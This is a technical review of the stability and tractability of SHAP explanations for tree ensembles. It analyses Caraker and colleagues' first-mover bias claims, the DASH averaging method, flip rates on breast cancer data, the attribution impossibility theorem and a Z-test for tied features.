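TreeSHAP is fast because a tree's output is a sum over leaves, and each leaf's output is a product with one factor per feature. Many other models have no such form. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so a fast way to compute them would also be a fast way to compute the average. Computing the average takes one sum over the leaves for a tree with independent features, but a sum over $2^{50}$ cases for a logistic regression with 50 yes-or-no features.

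There is probably no shortcut for the logistic regression. If its coefficients are large, the predicted probability is close to 1 when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold and close to 0 otherwise, so we could use the average prediction to work out how many cases exceed the threshold. Counting them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for that. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations, but tractable for linear regression and decision trees when the features are independent.

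The difficulty depends on which output is being explained. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a sum with one term per feature, so their interventional SHAP values are easy to compute, but the odds are a product and the integral applies to them. The output of a Cox model, which predicts survival, is also a product. Mohammadi and colleagues explained a Cox model for brain tumor patients with 396,065 features in 0.36 seconds per patient on a graphics processor, evaluating the integral at about 50 points. An exact calculation needs 198,033 points and took 311 seconds.

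*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that interventional SHAP values are tractable for tree ensembles that predict a number but not for those that output a class, even with independent features. A majority vote turns the sum of the trees' outputs into a yes or no, so one can no longer explain each tree separately and add up the results. TreeSHAP avoids this problem by explaining the averaged probability or the log-odds score rather than the final decision.

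Conditional SHAP values are even harder to compute. When features are correlated, computing them can be intractable even for a linear regression. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* concludes that no fix to TreeSHAP could make it compute them exactly for decision trees in polynomial time.

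## Correlated features in simulated data: how boosting comes to favor one of them

Interventional TreeSHAP values don't depend on the layout of the trees, and the newer algorithms keep rounding errors negligible. Retraining still changes the SHAP values when it changes the function that the model computes. When features are correlated, this can happen with almost no effect on accuracy, because a model can rely on any of them.

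Caraker and colleagues argue that boosting makes this worse through what they call first-mover bias. If one of two correlated features happens to enter the model first, later trees tend to choose it again, so it accumulates importance by chance.

### A perfect correlation in 2021

Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues had noticed the instability earlier, in *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods* (2021). Using random forests, scikit-learn's gradient boosting and XGBoost, they trained pairs of models that differed in the random seed, in the hyperparameters (settings such as the number and depth of the trees) or in noise added to the inputs. For each pair, they compared the two models' feature rankings by gain and by path-dependent SHAP values.

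On simulated data with 300 rows and a few features, a new seed or new hyperparameters hardly changed the feature rankings. With 150 features, the rank correlation fell to about 0.8 for XGBoost and gradient boosting, although the two models' predictions still agreed closely. SHAP was usually at least as stable as gain. On data about forest fires, the correlation after changing hyperparameters was about 0.9 for SHAP and 0.6 for gain.

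When only the seed changed, XGBoost's rankings were identical. To find out why, Yasodhara and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with ten redundant features that were equally useful for predicting the outcome. With each of 30 seeds, XGBoost gave all the importance to the first column. Shuffling the columns partly broke the pattern. XGBoost makes no random choices if every tree uses all rows and features, so changing the seed had no effect, and XGBoost broke ties by column order. The ranking was reproducible even though it reflected no difference in the features' usefulness, so a stability test that varies only the seed can miss the problem.

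### How an early choice could persist

Two highly correlated features are nearly tied at the first split, so chance variation in the sample, or in the random draw of rows and features for that tree, determines which one is chosen. The next tree fits the residuals, which now contain less of the signal that the two features share. According to Caraker and colleagues, the feature chosen first keeps a slight advantage in these residuals. The advantage is small in any one tree but adds up over hundreds of trees.

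To measure the accumulation directly, they tracked the top feature's share of importance within a group of five features that had correlations of 0.9 and equal effects on the outcome. The share grew steadily as they added trees to a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the importances.

Why the share grows is less clear. A simple calculation even predicts the opposite. Suppose each round of boosting fits a straight line on one feature and adds a fraction $\eta$ of the fit, the learning rate, to the model. Let $A$ and $B$ have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the outcome be their average plus noise. At the start, both features have the same covariance with the outcome, $(1+\rho)/2$. If the first round happens to use $A$, the covariances with the residuals $r$ become

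$$\operatorname{Cov}(r, A) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,(1-\eta), \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(r, B) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,(1-\eta\rho).$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, these are 0.855 for $A$ and 0.865 for $B$. The unused feature, $B$, is now the better choice, so the model would alternate between the two and would not concentrate on either.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. In their main worked example, the outcome depends on $A$ alone, and boosting chooses $A$ in the second round because $A$'s gain is $1/\rho^2$ times that of $B$, or 1.23 times at a correlation of 0.9. But $A$ had the same advantage before the first round, so the example does not show that being chosen first matters.

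Unlike this linear version, real boosted trees split at thresholds, have several levels, and are often built using only a random subset of the features. Caraker's team suggests that these differences stop the alternation and let one feature's chance early advantage grow. The team did not test the differences one at a time, so this explanation is less well established than the concentration itself.

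### One long sequence of trees against many short ones

The main simulation has 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, and different groups are independent. The outcome is a weighted sum of the ten group averages plus noise, with weights from 2.0 for the strongest group down to 0 for the weakest. For each of five values of $\rho$, Caraker and colleagues drew 50 data sets, retrained all the models and measured stability, the average rank correlation between the importances from different repetitions.

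They compared nine methods. The baseline was the common practice of training 30 XGBoost models with different hyperparameters and explaining the best one. Another method used a single model with about 15,000 trees. Two others averaged SHAP values over independently trained models. One of these was DASH, their own procedure, and the other was a plain average over 30 models that differed only in the seed.

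| Correlation within groups | Tuned single model | One very large model | Average over 30 seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

The single models became less stable at high correlations, while the averages did not. All the values are close to 1, partly because reordering features within a group barely lowers the rank correlation. If every repetition ranked the ten groups correctly but ordered the five features within each group at random, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.990. Swaps within groups therefore explain little of the difference between 0.958 and 0.977. Most of it must come from features in different groups changing places, which can happen when a model relies heavily on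 one feature in a weak group and very little on one in a stronger group.

The effect is clearer in how closely repetitions agree on the five top-ranked features. These should be the five members of the strongest group, each with a true importance of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the second group. At a correlation of 0.9, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.55 for the tuned single model, 0.43 for the very large one, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for plain averaging.

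The very large model is Caraker's chief evidence that long sequences of trees cause the instability. It has about as many trees as DASH's 200 models combined and also restricts each tree to a subset of the features, so the obvious difference is that its trees all depend on one another. But it was also the least stable method at a correlation of 0, where no feature can stand in for another. DASH was more stable by 0.018 there and by 0.039 at a correlation of 0.9, so nearly half of the gap at 0.9 was present without any correlation. The large model also predicted worse, with a typical error of 0.733 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.591 for the models behind DASH. Noise alone accounts for 0.5. Tuning the depth and learning rate raised the large model's stability only from 0.938 to 0.948. Some of its instability may simply come from a poor fit.

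### DASH and plain averaging

DASH stands for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. It has five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random hyperparameters. Each tree sees only 10% to 50% of the features, which forces the models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models whose validation error is within 0.08 of the best. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.9, about 46 models passed.
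3. Choose up to 30 of these that use the features in different ways. The program starts with the most accurate model, repeatedly adds the one whose gain importances are least like those of any model already chosen, and stops when the remaining models are too similar. It usually chose about 12.
4. Compute interventional SHAP values for each chosen model on the same held-out rows, with 100 background rows, and average them for each row and feature.
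5. Report how much the models disagree about each feature.

Averaging works because chance determines which feature each model favors, independently of the other models. Models that favor $A$ offset those that favor $B$, and the variance due to this randomness is inversely proportional to the number of models. In the simulation, stability leveled off at about 20 models.

Choosing diverse models in step 3 contributed little to stability. Plain averaging over seeds was as stable as DASH, and so was averaging 30 models drawn at random from those that passed the accuracy filter, with a stability of 0.976. Caraker and colleagues conclude that independence between the models is what matters. Choosing diverse models did spread importance slightly more evenly within groups than choosing at random. It also saved time, because DASH had to explain only about 12 models. One repetition took 140 seconds,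 compared with 234 seconds for 30 reseeded models.

Plain averaging and DASH no longer tied when the outcome contained a square, a product and a sine wave. At a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.811 for the tuned single model, 0.857 for plain averaging and 0.887 for DASH. Without correlation, all three were at about 0.93, so averaging recovered only part of the stability lost to correlation. Independently trained models may learn different interactions. Averaging their SHAP values then combines explanations of models that differ in the functions they learned as well as in which of the interchangeable features they use.

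Plain averaging was also less stable than DASH on a real data set of 21,263 superconductors with 81 features, where only the seeds changed between repetitions. Its stability was 0.924, compared with 0.964 for DASH and 0.840 for the tuned single model. Averaging the most accurate models from DASH's population, regardless of diversity, gave a higher stability than DASH, 0.976. On California housing data, with eight features, the tuned single model already had a stability of 0.969, and averaging raised it by less than 0.01.

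The disagreement score from step 5 divides the spread of a feature's SHAP values across models by the feature's importance. It is meant to detect correlated features whose importance depends on the model, but a high score mostly indicates a weak feature. In the linear simulation, the scores ranked the features almost exactly in reverse order of true importance, with a rank correlation of about −0.99, even when no features were correlated. A high score is stronger evidence of correlation when the feature is also important, which is why Caraker's team plots the score against importance.

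By linearity, the average of several models' interventional SHAP values is exactly the SHAP value of a model that averages their predictions, as long as the background rows are the same. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker and colleagues, presents DASH as a change in the explanation that leaves the deployed model as it is, but the averaged values explain the averaged model. They add up to the averaged model's prediction, and not necessarily to that of the deployed model, which may rely heavily on one feature of a correlated pair. An analyst who wants stable explanations of the predictions in use could deploy the averaged model too. An analyst who keeps the single model can still use DASH to check whether that model's feature ranking depends on luck.

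### How much comes from the data and how much from the model

Each repetition of the main simulation uses new data and new models, so the stability figures combine variation from both. To separate the two, Caraker and colleagues drew seven data sets with a correlation of 0.9 and combined each with the same seven model seeds, which gave 49 sets of importances. The variation comes mainly from the data if the importances change mostly with the data set, and from model selection if they change mostly with the seed. The rest is noise and interaction, as when a seed matters for one data set but not for another.

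| Source of variance | Tuned single model | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 37.6% | 73.6% |
| Model selection | 40.6% | 16.2% |
| Interaction and noise | 21.8% | 10.2% |

For a single model, the choice of model mattered about as much as the sample. With only seven data sets and seven seeds, the difference of three percentage points means little. "Model selection" also includes changes in hyperparameters as well as the seed, because the tuned single model comes from a search over 30 sets of hyperparameters, and a new seed can change which set the search selects.

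The percentages for DASH are shares of a smaller total. In absolute terms, averaging cut the variation from model selection by 86% and the variation from the data by 31%. When the data stayed the same and only the model seeds changed, stability was 0.978 for the single model and 0.995 for DASH. Averaging over more models can bring DASH's stability closer to 1, but all those models learn from the same sample, so agreement between them does not show that a fresh sample would give the same ranking.

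### The predicted importance ratio

Caraker and colleagues also derive a formula for how strongly boosting favors the first feature. Take again $A$ and $B$ with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and suppose $A$ goes first. The part of $B$ that $A$ cannot predict is $B - \rho A$, which has variance $1 - \rho^2$. The derivation assumes that from then on, the features attract splits in proportion to 1 for $A$ and $1 - \rho^2$ for $B$. Out of $T$ splits, they get

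$$n_A = \frac{T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad n_B = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}.$$

If a feature's SHAP importance is proportional to its number of splits, the ratio of the importances is

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, $A$ should be 5.26 times as important as $B$. As the correlation approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit.

The team checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, so the algebra is right. But they assumed the split counts as axioms, and the argument for them has a gap because it subtracts the signal that $A$ has already explained from $B$ but not from $A$. In the linear example above, a model with a learning rate of 1 would fit all the signal it could from $A$ in the first round, and the residuals would then have no covariance with $A$.

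To test the formula, they trained XGBoost models of 100 trees on 2,000 rows, with ten features in two groups of five. The table gives the ratio of split counts within a group, averaged over 30 seeds:

| Tree depth | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
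| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

The ratio rises with the correlation, but much less than predicted. The formula overestimates the ratio by a factor of two to four at a correlation of 0.9, and by a factor of four to eight at 0.95. This was not an ideal test of the formula, because the derivation assumes a small learning rate and the models used a rate of 1.0.

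For trees with a single split, a correction brings the formula close to the data at high correlations. One split of a normally distributed feature at its mean captures only $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of its variance. Replacing $\rho^2$ by $0.64\rho^2$ gives a ratio of 2.07 at a correlation of 0.9, near the observed 1.99. The corrected ratio can never exceed 2.75, whereas the original grows without limit. The same form of correction fails for deeper trees. At depth 6, the best-fitting version predicts 1.06 at a correlation of 0.3, where the observed ratio is 1.65. At depth 10, most of the imbalance is already present at the lowest correlation, so something other than correlation must cause it. Caraker and colleagues suggest that deep trees overfit to the first feature, and they advise treating the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

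Split counts are also an imperfect proxy for SHAP values. In a test of whether the two are proportional on breast cancer data, the importance per split varied between features by 35% for trees of depth 1 and by 66% for trees of depth 6.

The main simulation allows a check with SHAP values themselves. For the tuned single model at a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the importances within a group was on average 23% of their mean, and even with no correlation it was 16%. It would be 23% if one feature had about 1.7 times the importance of each of the other four, and 92% if it had 5.26 times their importance. Boosting favored some features over their equals in this simulation, but only moderately.

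### Random forests

In a random forest, no tree depends on the residuals of another, so a feature's chance advantage in early trees does not accumulate. Caraker and colleagues argue that each of $m$ interchangeable features should get about $T/m$ of $T$ splits, give or take an amount proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of two features' split counts then approaches 1 as the forest grows.

They call this argument informal, and it leaves out the fact that all the trees learn from the same data set. In the symmetric fever-and-cough data, 100 patients had only a fever and 100 had only a cough. Suppose a sample instead has 90 with only a fever and 110 with only a cough. A single-split tree splits on the rarer symptom, which is fever in about 92% of bootstrap samples of these rows. Fever would get more than ten times as many splits as cough, however many trees the forest has, and another sample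 could reverse the imbalance. Adding trees removes the variation between seeds but not between samples. Many forests also limit each split to a random subset of the features, which would weaken the effect.

The few experiments give mixed results. In the linear simulation with a correlation of 0.9, forests matched DASH's stability, at 0.978. But their agreement on the top five features was only 0.375, lower than for any boosted model, and their typical error was 0.957, compared with 0.591. On the California housing data, a forest was the most stable method, at 0.998, but also the least accurate of those reported. These differences in accuracy make the comparisons hard to interpret.

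In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) used 47 features to predict whether each of 5,964 shipments of medical supplies went by air. The forest and gradient boosting were almost equally accurate, at 86.8% and 86.7%. Over 20 retrainings, each with a new seed and a new split into training and test data, the rank correlation of the SHAP importances averaged between 0.76 and 0.79 for the two models. The overlap of the top five features (the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list) was 0.80 for boosting and 0.76 for the forest.

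So forests had no clear advantage there, but the study was not designed to detect first-mover bias. Balfaqih and Arief did not vary the correlations between features, and 38 of the features indicate the destination country. They also used Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from sampled feature sets, and explained only 100 shipments per retraining, so some of the variation comes from the explanations rather than the models.

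### Equal credit as the truth

Caraker's team also reports how accurate the importances are. They define a feature's true importance as its group's weight divided by five, so that all members of a group get equal credit. By this standard, DASH and plain averaging did better than the tuned single model, with rank correlations to the truth of about 0.99 and 0.98 when the correlation between features was 0.9.

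Equal credit is correct for the function that generated the data. The outcome depends on the group averages, so every member of a group has the same coefficient and the same interventional importance. But a fitted model that relies mostly on one member has unequal SHAP values because its function weights the members unequally, and equal credit would be incorrect for that model. Caraker and colleagues therefore describe their accuracy measure as agreement with a chosen target, and say that DASH distributes importance evenly partly by design.

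Highly correlated features in real data need not have equal effects. One simulation therefore used an outcome that depends on only one of two correlated features. All methods ranked the causal feature first in every repetition. At a correlation of 0.9, the other feature received 6.8% of the importance with the tuned single model, 7.4% with plain averaging and 8.9% with DASH. With DASH, this share grew from 4.6% at a correlation of 0.5 to 17.3% at 0.95. DASH limits each tree to at most half of the features, here one of the two, so many trees had no access to the causal feature. The resulting more even distribution of importance is slightly less useful to someone looking for causes.

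The choice of ground truth also affected the 2021 study. Yasodhara and colleagues ranked their simulated features by coefficient size and found that SHAP ranked the top feature of five first only about half of the time. Some of the features were continuous between 0 and 1, and others were binary. In a linear model, an evenly split binary feature has twice the mean absolute SHAP value of a uniformly distributed one with the same coefficient, because its values lie farther from their average. So some of the apparent errors may have been correct rankings by a different standard.

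### Replication

No independent group seems to have repeated Caraker's simulations, and the same three researchers produced both the theory and the experiments. They published their code and wrote down eleven success criteria before the final run, but did not register the criteria publicly. DASH met all eleven, including one for the California housing data, where the improvement was not statistically significant.

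A replication could also investigate the mechanism, but it would need a long boosted model that predicts as well as the short ones, so that poor fit cannot explain the instability. Varying tree depth and feature sampling separately would show which of them, if either, gives a lasting advantage to a feature that happens to be chosen for the first split.

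## Breast cancer measurements: rankings that reverse, and a proof that some must

Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, as they can be in a simulation, so Caraker and colleagues also retrained XGBoost to predict whether a tumor is malignant, using the Wisconsin breast cancer data on 569 tumors. The measurements come from digitized images of cells drawn from each tumor with a fine needle. They cover ten properties of the cell nuclei, such as radius, perimeter, area and concavity. Each property appears as a mean, a standard error and a "worst" value (the average of the three largest), which gives 30 features and 435 pairs of features.

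Radius, perimeter and area all measure size, and 21 pairs of measurements have correlations above 0.9. The perimeter of a round nucleus determines its area, so a split on perimeter can separate the tumors almost the same way as a split on area.

### Which pairs changed places

Caraker's team trained 50 XGBoost models with different seeds, each with 100 trees up to six splits deep, and compared the features' mean absolute SHAP values. Worst perimeter and worst area, whose correlation is 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%. The table shows this pair and four others.

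| Pair | Correlation | Models with the rarer order | Pairs of models that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% | 51% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% | 50% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% | 47% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% | 41% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% | 4% |

The last two columns are needed because Caraker and colleagues use "flip rate" for two different quantities. In some experiments it is the share of model pairs that disagree, and in others it is the share of models with the rarer order. Their figures for these five feature pairs must be shares of models, because 2% is one model in 50, and even one model with the rarer order would make 4% of model pairs disagree. So 24 models ranked worst perimeter and worst area in one order, and 26 ranked them in the other. The last column converts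 the figures to shares of model pairs, which can slightly exceed 50% because no model is paired with itself.

Mean area and mean concave points kept their order in 49 of the 50 models despite a correlation of 0.82, because their importances differ clearly. Even among the most similar features, correlation alone is a poor guide to how often two features swap ranks. Worst radius and worst perimeter swapped less often than worst perimeter and worst area, although the first pair is more strongly correlated.

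The top of the ranking was unstable too. Caraker and colleagues counted 24 different top-three rankings in 50 retrainings on these data. If a study trains one model and names its three strongest predictors of malignancy, retraining therefore has a good chance of changing those predictors or their order.

### Test sets, training rows and other libraries

Each of the 50 models had its own seed and its own random split into training and test data. Caraker and colleagues called a pair unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%, and found 162 unstable pairs (37%). When they fixed the split and changed only the seed, with each tree using a random 80% of the training rows, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. They attribute about 63% of the instability to randomness in training and the rest to the changing test sets.

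That division is too simple, because a new split also changes the training rows, so the difference between 162 and 102 is not due to the test set alone. The two counts also seem to use different flip rates. The highest flip rate in the run with a fixed split was 0.51, which is possible only if the rate is the share of model pairs that disagree. By that measure, a feature pair is unstable if three of the 50 models disagree with the rest, while the other measure requires six. Using the other measure would probably lower the count of 102.

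Other software gave similar results. When the splits changed, LightGBM had 183 unstable pairs and CatBoost had 160. Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP. In one comparison, 91% of the pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41% under SHAP. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, so most of the instability comes from the models rather than from the Shapley values.

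To test whether the instability depends on randomness inside XGBoost, Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed, turned off random row sampling, and trained 50 models on different 80% subsamples of the data. This produced 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when the data stayed the same and XGBoost sampled rows at random, so changing the rows is enough to reverse rankings. The average rank correlation between models was also slightly higher (0.46 compared with 0.39). Changing the rows therefore caused less instability by both measures, although they describe it as comparable or greater. Any two subsamples share about 80% of their rows, so fresh samples of tumors would probably vary more.

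These rank correlations are surprisingly low. If only 67 of all 435 pairs were unstable, the average correlation should be around 0.7 or higher, unless there were many ties. The counts of 45 and 67 may therefore cover only some of the pairs, so comparing them with the 102 and 162 would be unwise.

### Averaging models on the tumor data

The companion paper on first-mover bias measured stability on the same data as the average rank correlation between repeated runs. Caraker and colleagues kept one data split and repeated each method 50 times with new seeds:

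| Method | Stability |
|---|---|
| Best of 200 tuned models | 0.339 |
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.376 |
| Average over models that differ only in the seed | 0.862 |
| Average over randomly chosen accurate models | 0.919 |
| Random forest | 0.922 |
| DASH | 0.925 |

DASH, which averages the SHAP values of independently trained models, raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925, a far larger gain than in any of the simulations. Picking accurate models at random did almost as well, so DASH's rule for choosing dissimilar models again contributed little. Both methods vary the hyperparameters and limit each tree to a subset of the features, which probably explains their advantage over averaging across seeds.

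Much of the low starting correlation of 0.376 comes from tuning. A rank correlation that low typically means that two models disagree about more than a third of the 435 feature pairs. In the flip-rate experiment, where the hyperparameters were fixed, two of the 50 models disagreed about only 37 pairs on average, even though their training rows also differed. Tuning probably lowers stability because each search selects different hyperparameters, which is how Caraker and colleagues explain the even lower stability with 200 candidates. An analyst who reuses the same hyperparameters at every retraining should see more stable rankings than 0.376 suggests, although near-ties such as perimeter and area will still flip.

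### The survey of 77 datasets

To see how common such reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and computed SHAP values on a fixed set of 500 rows. They checked every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one of these pairs appeared in its less common order in three or more of the 20 models.

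By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more. When the team repeated the analysis on eight datasets with three sets of hyperparameters, four to six of the datasets were unstable, depending on the set.

The team calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because a pair that truly has the rarer order in 10% of models would reach three out of 20 only about a third of the time. But chance can also push a count up, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 68%. A pair that truly has the rarer order in 5% of models reaches three out of 20 in 7.5% of cases. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and they vary independently, there is a 79% chance that at least one crosses the threshold. A dataset with many features can thus count as unstable even if every pair's true share is below the threshold, which may explain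 part of the jump from small to large datasets.

An unstable pair can also be harmless if both features are near the bottom of the ranking. A separate experiment found that 1 of 28 pairs was unstable for California housing, 10 of 91 for census data on income, and 2,975 of 7,875 for data on crime in American communities. In loan data from Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but all three kept their order because their importances were far apart.

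### Why no ranking can agree with every model

Averaging gives one ranking for all retrained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that such a ranking has to give something up. Suppose two good models rank worst perimeter and worst area in opposite orders. Then no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it never puts a feature above another one to which a model gives more importance, and this holds for every good model.
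- Stable: it is the same for all the models.
- Complete: for every pair of features, it puts one above the other.

The proof has two cases, because a complete ranking must put either perimeter or area ahead of the other. Suppose it puts perimeter ahead. Because the ranking is stable, perimeter is also ahead for the model that gives area more importance. The ranking contradicts that model, so it is not faithful. If the ranking puts area ahead instead, it contradicts the model that gives perimeter more importance.

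Giving up any one of the properties removes the conflict. Each model's SHAP ranking is faithful and complete but changes when the model is retrained. An alphabetical ranking is stable and complete but not faithful. A ranking that leaves perimeter and area unordered can be faithful and stable but is not complete.

This last option is available only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, where a ranking may leave a pair of features unordered but may not contradict a model's order. Caraker and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a faithful ranking must put area above perimeter if a model gives area more importance. If two models order the features differently, a stable ranking would have to put each feature above the other to be faithful to both. Faithfulness and stability are then incompatible, even if the ranking doesn't have to be complete.

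The theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption, because one ranking cannot match two models that disagree. The team admits this in an appendix that compares the result with Arrow's theorem on voting, calling its own version "trivially impossible". The proof uses neither correlation nor any property of Shapley values. Even one disagreement is enough, so the theorem also applies to mean area and mean concave points, which swapped places in one model out of 50.

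Equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders if the features are exactly interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns would not change the distribution of the data. If we take a model that gives the two features unequal importance and swap them in all its splits, the new model predicts equally well, but the two importances are reversed. If training treats all columns alike, it is equally likely to produce either model, so any fixed ranking of the two features contradicts half of the models that give them unequal importance.

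Real features don't meet this condition exactly. If two features are only nearly interchangeable, the swapped model predicts slightly worse, though it may still qualify for the Rashomon set. Training doesn't always treat columns alike either, since XGBoost without random sampling breaks ties by column order. The evidence that good models rank perimeter and area differently comes from the 50 retrained models, not from a proof.

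### What the computer-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues used Lean to check that the theorem's conclusion follows, without further assumptions, if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. The check cannot confirm that models trained on a particular dataset do this.

The paper counts 304 other results in Lean, but most are definitions or short steps, and only 80 of the 305 proofs have five or more lines. Many of the quantitative results, such as the predicted importance ratio, depend on axioms about how boosting distributes its splits. Lean cannot test whether those axioms hold for real models.

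The formal check was still useful because it exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. One axiom stated that every collection of models favors the features of a correlated group equally often, which is false for a collection of identical models. The team then constructed an example with four features that satisfies all the corrected axioms, which shows that the axioms are consistent. Caraker and colleagues later reduced the number of axioms from 16 to six in the online repository of the proofs.

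*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit, which concerns a single model. For moderately rich classes of models, SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves.

### Leaving pairs unranked

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), by Laberge and colleagues, had already proposed an incomplete ranking. It places one feature above another only if all good models do, and leaves all other pairs incomparable. The result is a partial order. It is always consistent, because if every good model ranks A above B and B above C, then every good model also ranks A above C.

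They illustrate this with a house that sold for $466,000. The good models predicted prices between $350,000 and $415,000, and in all of them the top rating for overall quality was the most important reason for the high prediction. Three other features also mattered in every model: the very large first floor, the very large garage and the absence of a second floor. The order of these three varied between models, so the partial order ranks them below the quality rating but not against each other. Models that agree can still be wrong, and all of these underestimated the price by at least $51,000.

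The garage and the first floor are incomparable, which means that the partial order does not rank them, not that they are equally important. Requiring all models to agree is also strict. If just one of 50 models reversed the order of mean area and mean concave points, the pair would be left unranked, and adding models can increase the number of incomparable pairs but never reduce it.

Averaging alone ranks almost every pair of features, because two averages are almost never exactly equal. Over the 50 breast cancer models, the mean importance was 0.940 for worst perimeter and 0.901 for worst area. These averages put perimeter first, the opposite of the order in nearly half of the models. To leave such pairs unranked, the analyst also needs a rule for when a difference is too small to count.

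Caraker and colleagues tested one such rule on simulated data, ranking two features only if the confidence intervals of their importances didn't overlap. At a correlation of 0.5, the rule ranked about 55% of the pairs within correlated groups, with a flip rate of 0.2% among those pairs. Ranking all the pairs by their average importances over 25 models gave a flip rate of 3.8%, compared with 16% for single models. At a correlation of 0.9, the rule's advantage over averaging nearly disappeared, with flip rates of 3.1% for the rule and 3.7% for averaging.

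### The Z-test

The paper's main tool for identifying unreliable pairs is a Z-test. For each of $M$ retrained models, subtract the importance of one feature from that of the other. Let $\bar D$ be the average of these differences and $s$ their standard deviation. The test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}.$$

The denominator is the standard error of the average. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the data are compatible with equal importance at the usual 5% level, and the team recommends reporting the two features as tied. They suggest starting with five models.

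For worst perimeter and worst area, the average difference is 0.039 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, a ratio of 0.15. With 50 models, $Z$ is about $0.15 \times \sqrt{50} = 1.06$, so even 50 models are not enough to establish which feature is more important.

A $Z$ above 1.96 establishes the order of the averages, but many single models can still reverse it. Caraker and colleagues claim more, writing that the flip rate is then at most about 2.5% and the ranking is stable. But $Z$ grows with the number of models, $M$, while the disagreement between single models does not shrink. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of models with the rarer order is roughly $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With 25 models and $Z = 1.96$, this is $\Phi(-0.39)$, so about 35% of retrained models would reverse the order.

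Five models are also too few to use the cutoff of 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself uncertain. The correct cutoff from the t-distribution is 2.78. With 1.96, about 12% of the pairs that are truly equal would count as different.

The test did track instability on the breast cancer data, where the correlation between $Z$ and the flip rate was −0.89. Part of that correlation is automatic, because $Z$ and the flip rate come from the same models. Replacing the importances with random numbers still gave −0.56. Among the pairs with $Z$ below 2, where the test would be most useful, the correlation was −0.53.

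The paper's sample code trains 25 XGBoost models, changing only the seed. With XGBoost's default settings the seed has no effect, so all the standard deviations would be zero and the test would be meaningless. To get models that differ, the analyst has to turn on random sampling or change the training rows.

### Predicting the flip rate

Let $\Delta$ be the true average difference between two importances, without its sign, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models. Under a normal distribution, the share of models with the rarer order is

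$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the average difference equals one standard deviation, 16% of the models reverse the order, rising to 31% if it is half a standard deviation. For perimeter and area, the formula gives $\Phi(-0.15) = 44\%$, close to the observed 48%.

Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets:

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Pairs | Observed flip rate | Formula |
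|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Above 3 | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

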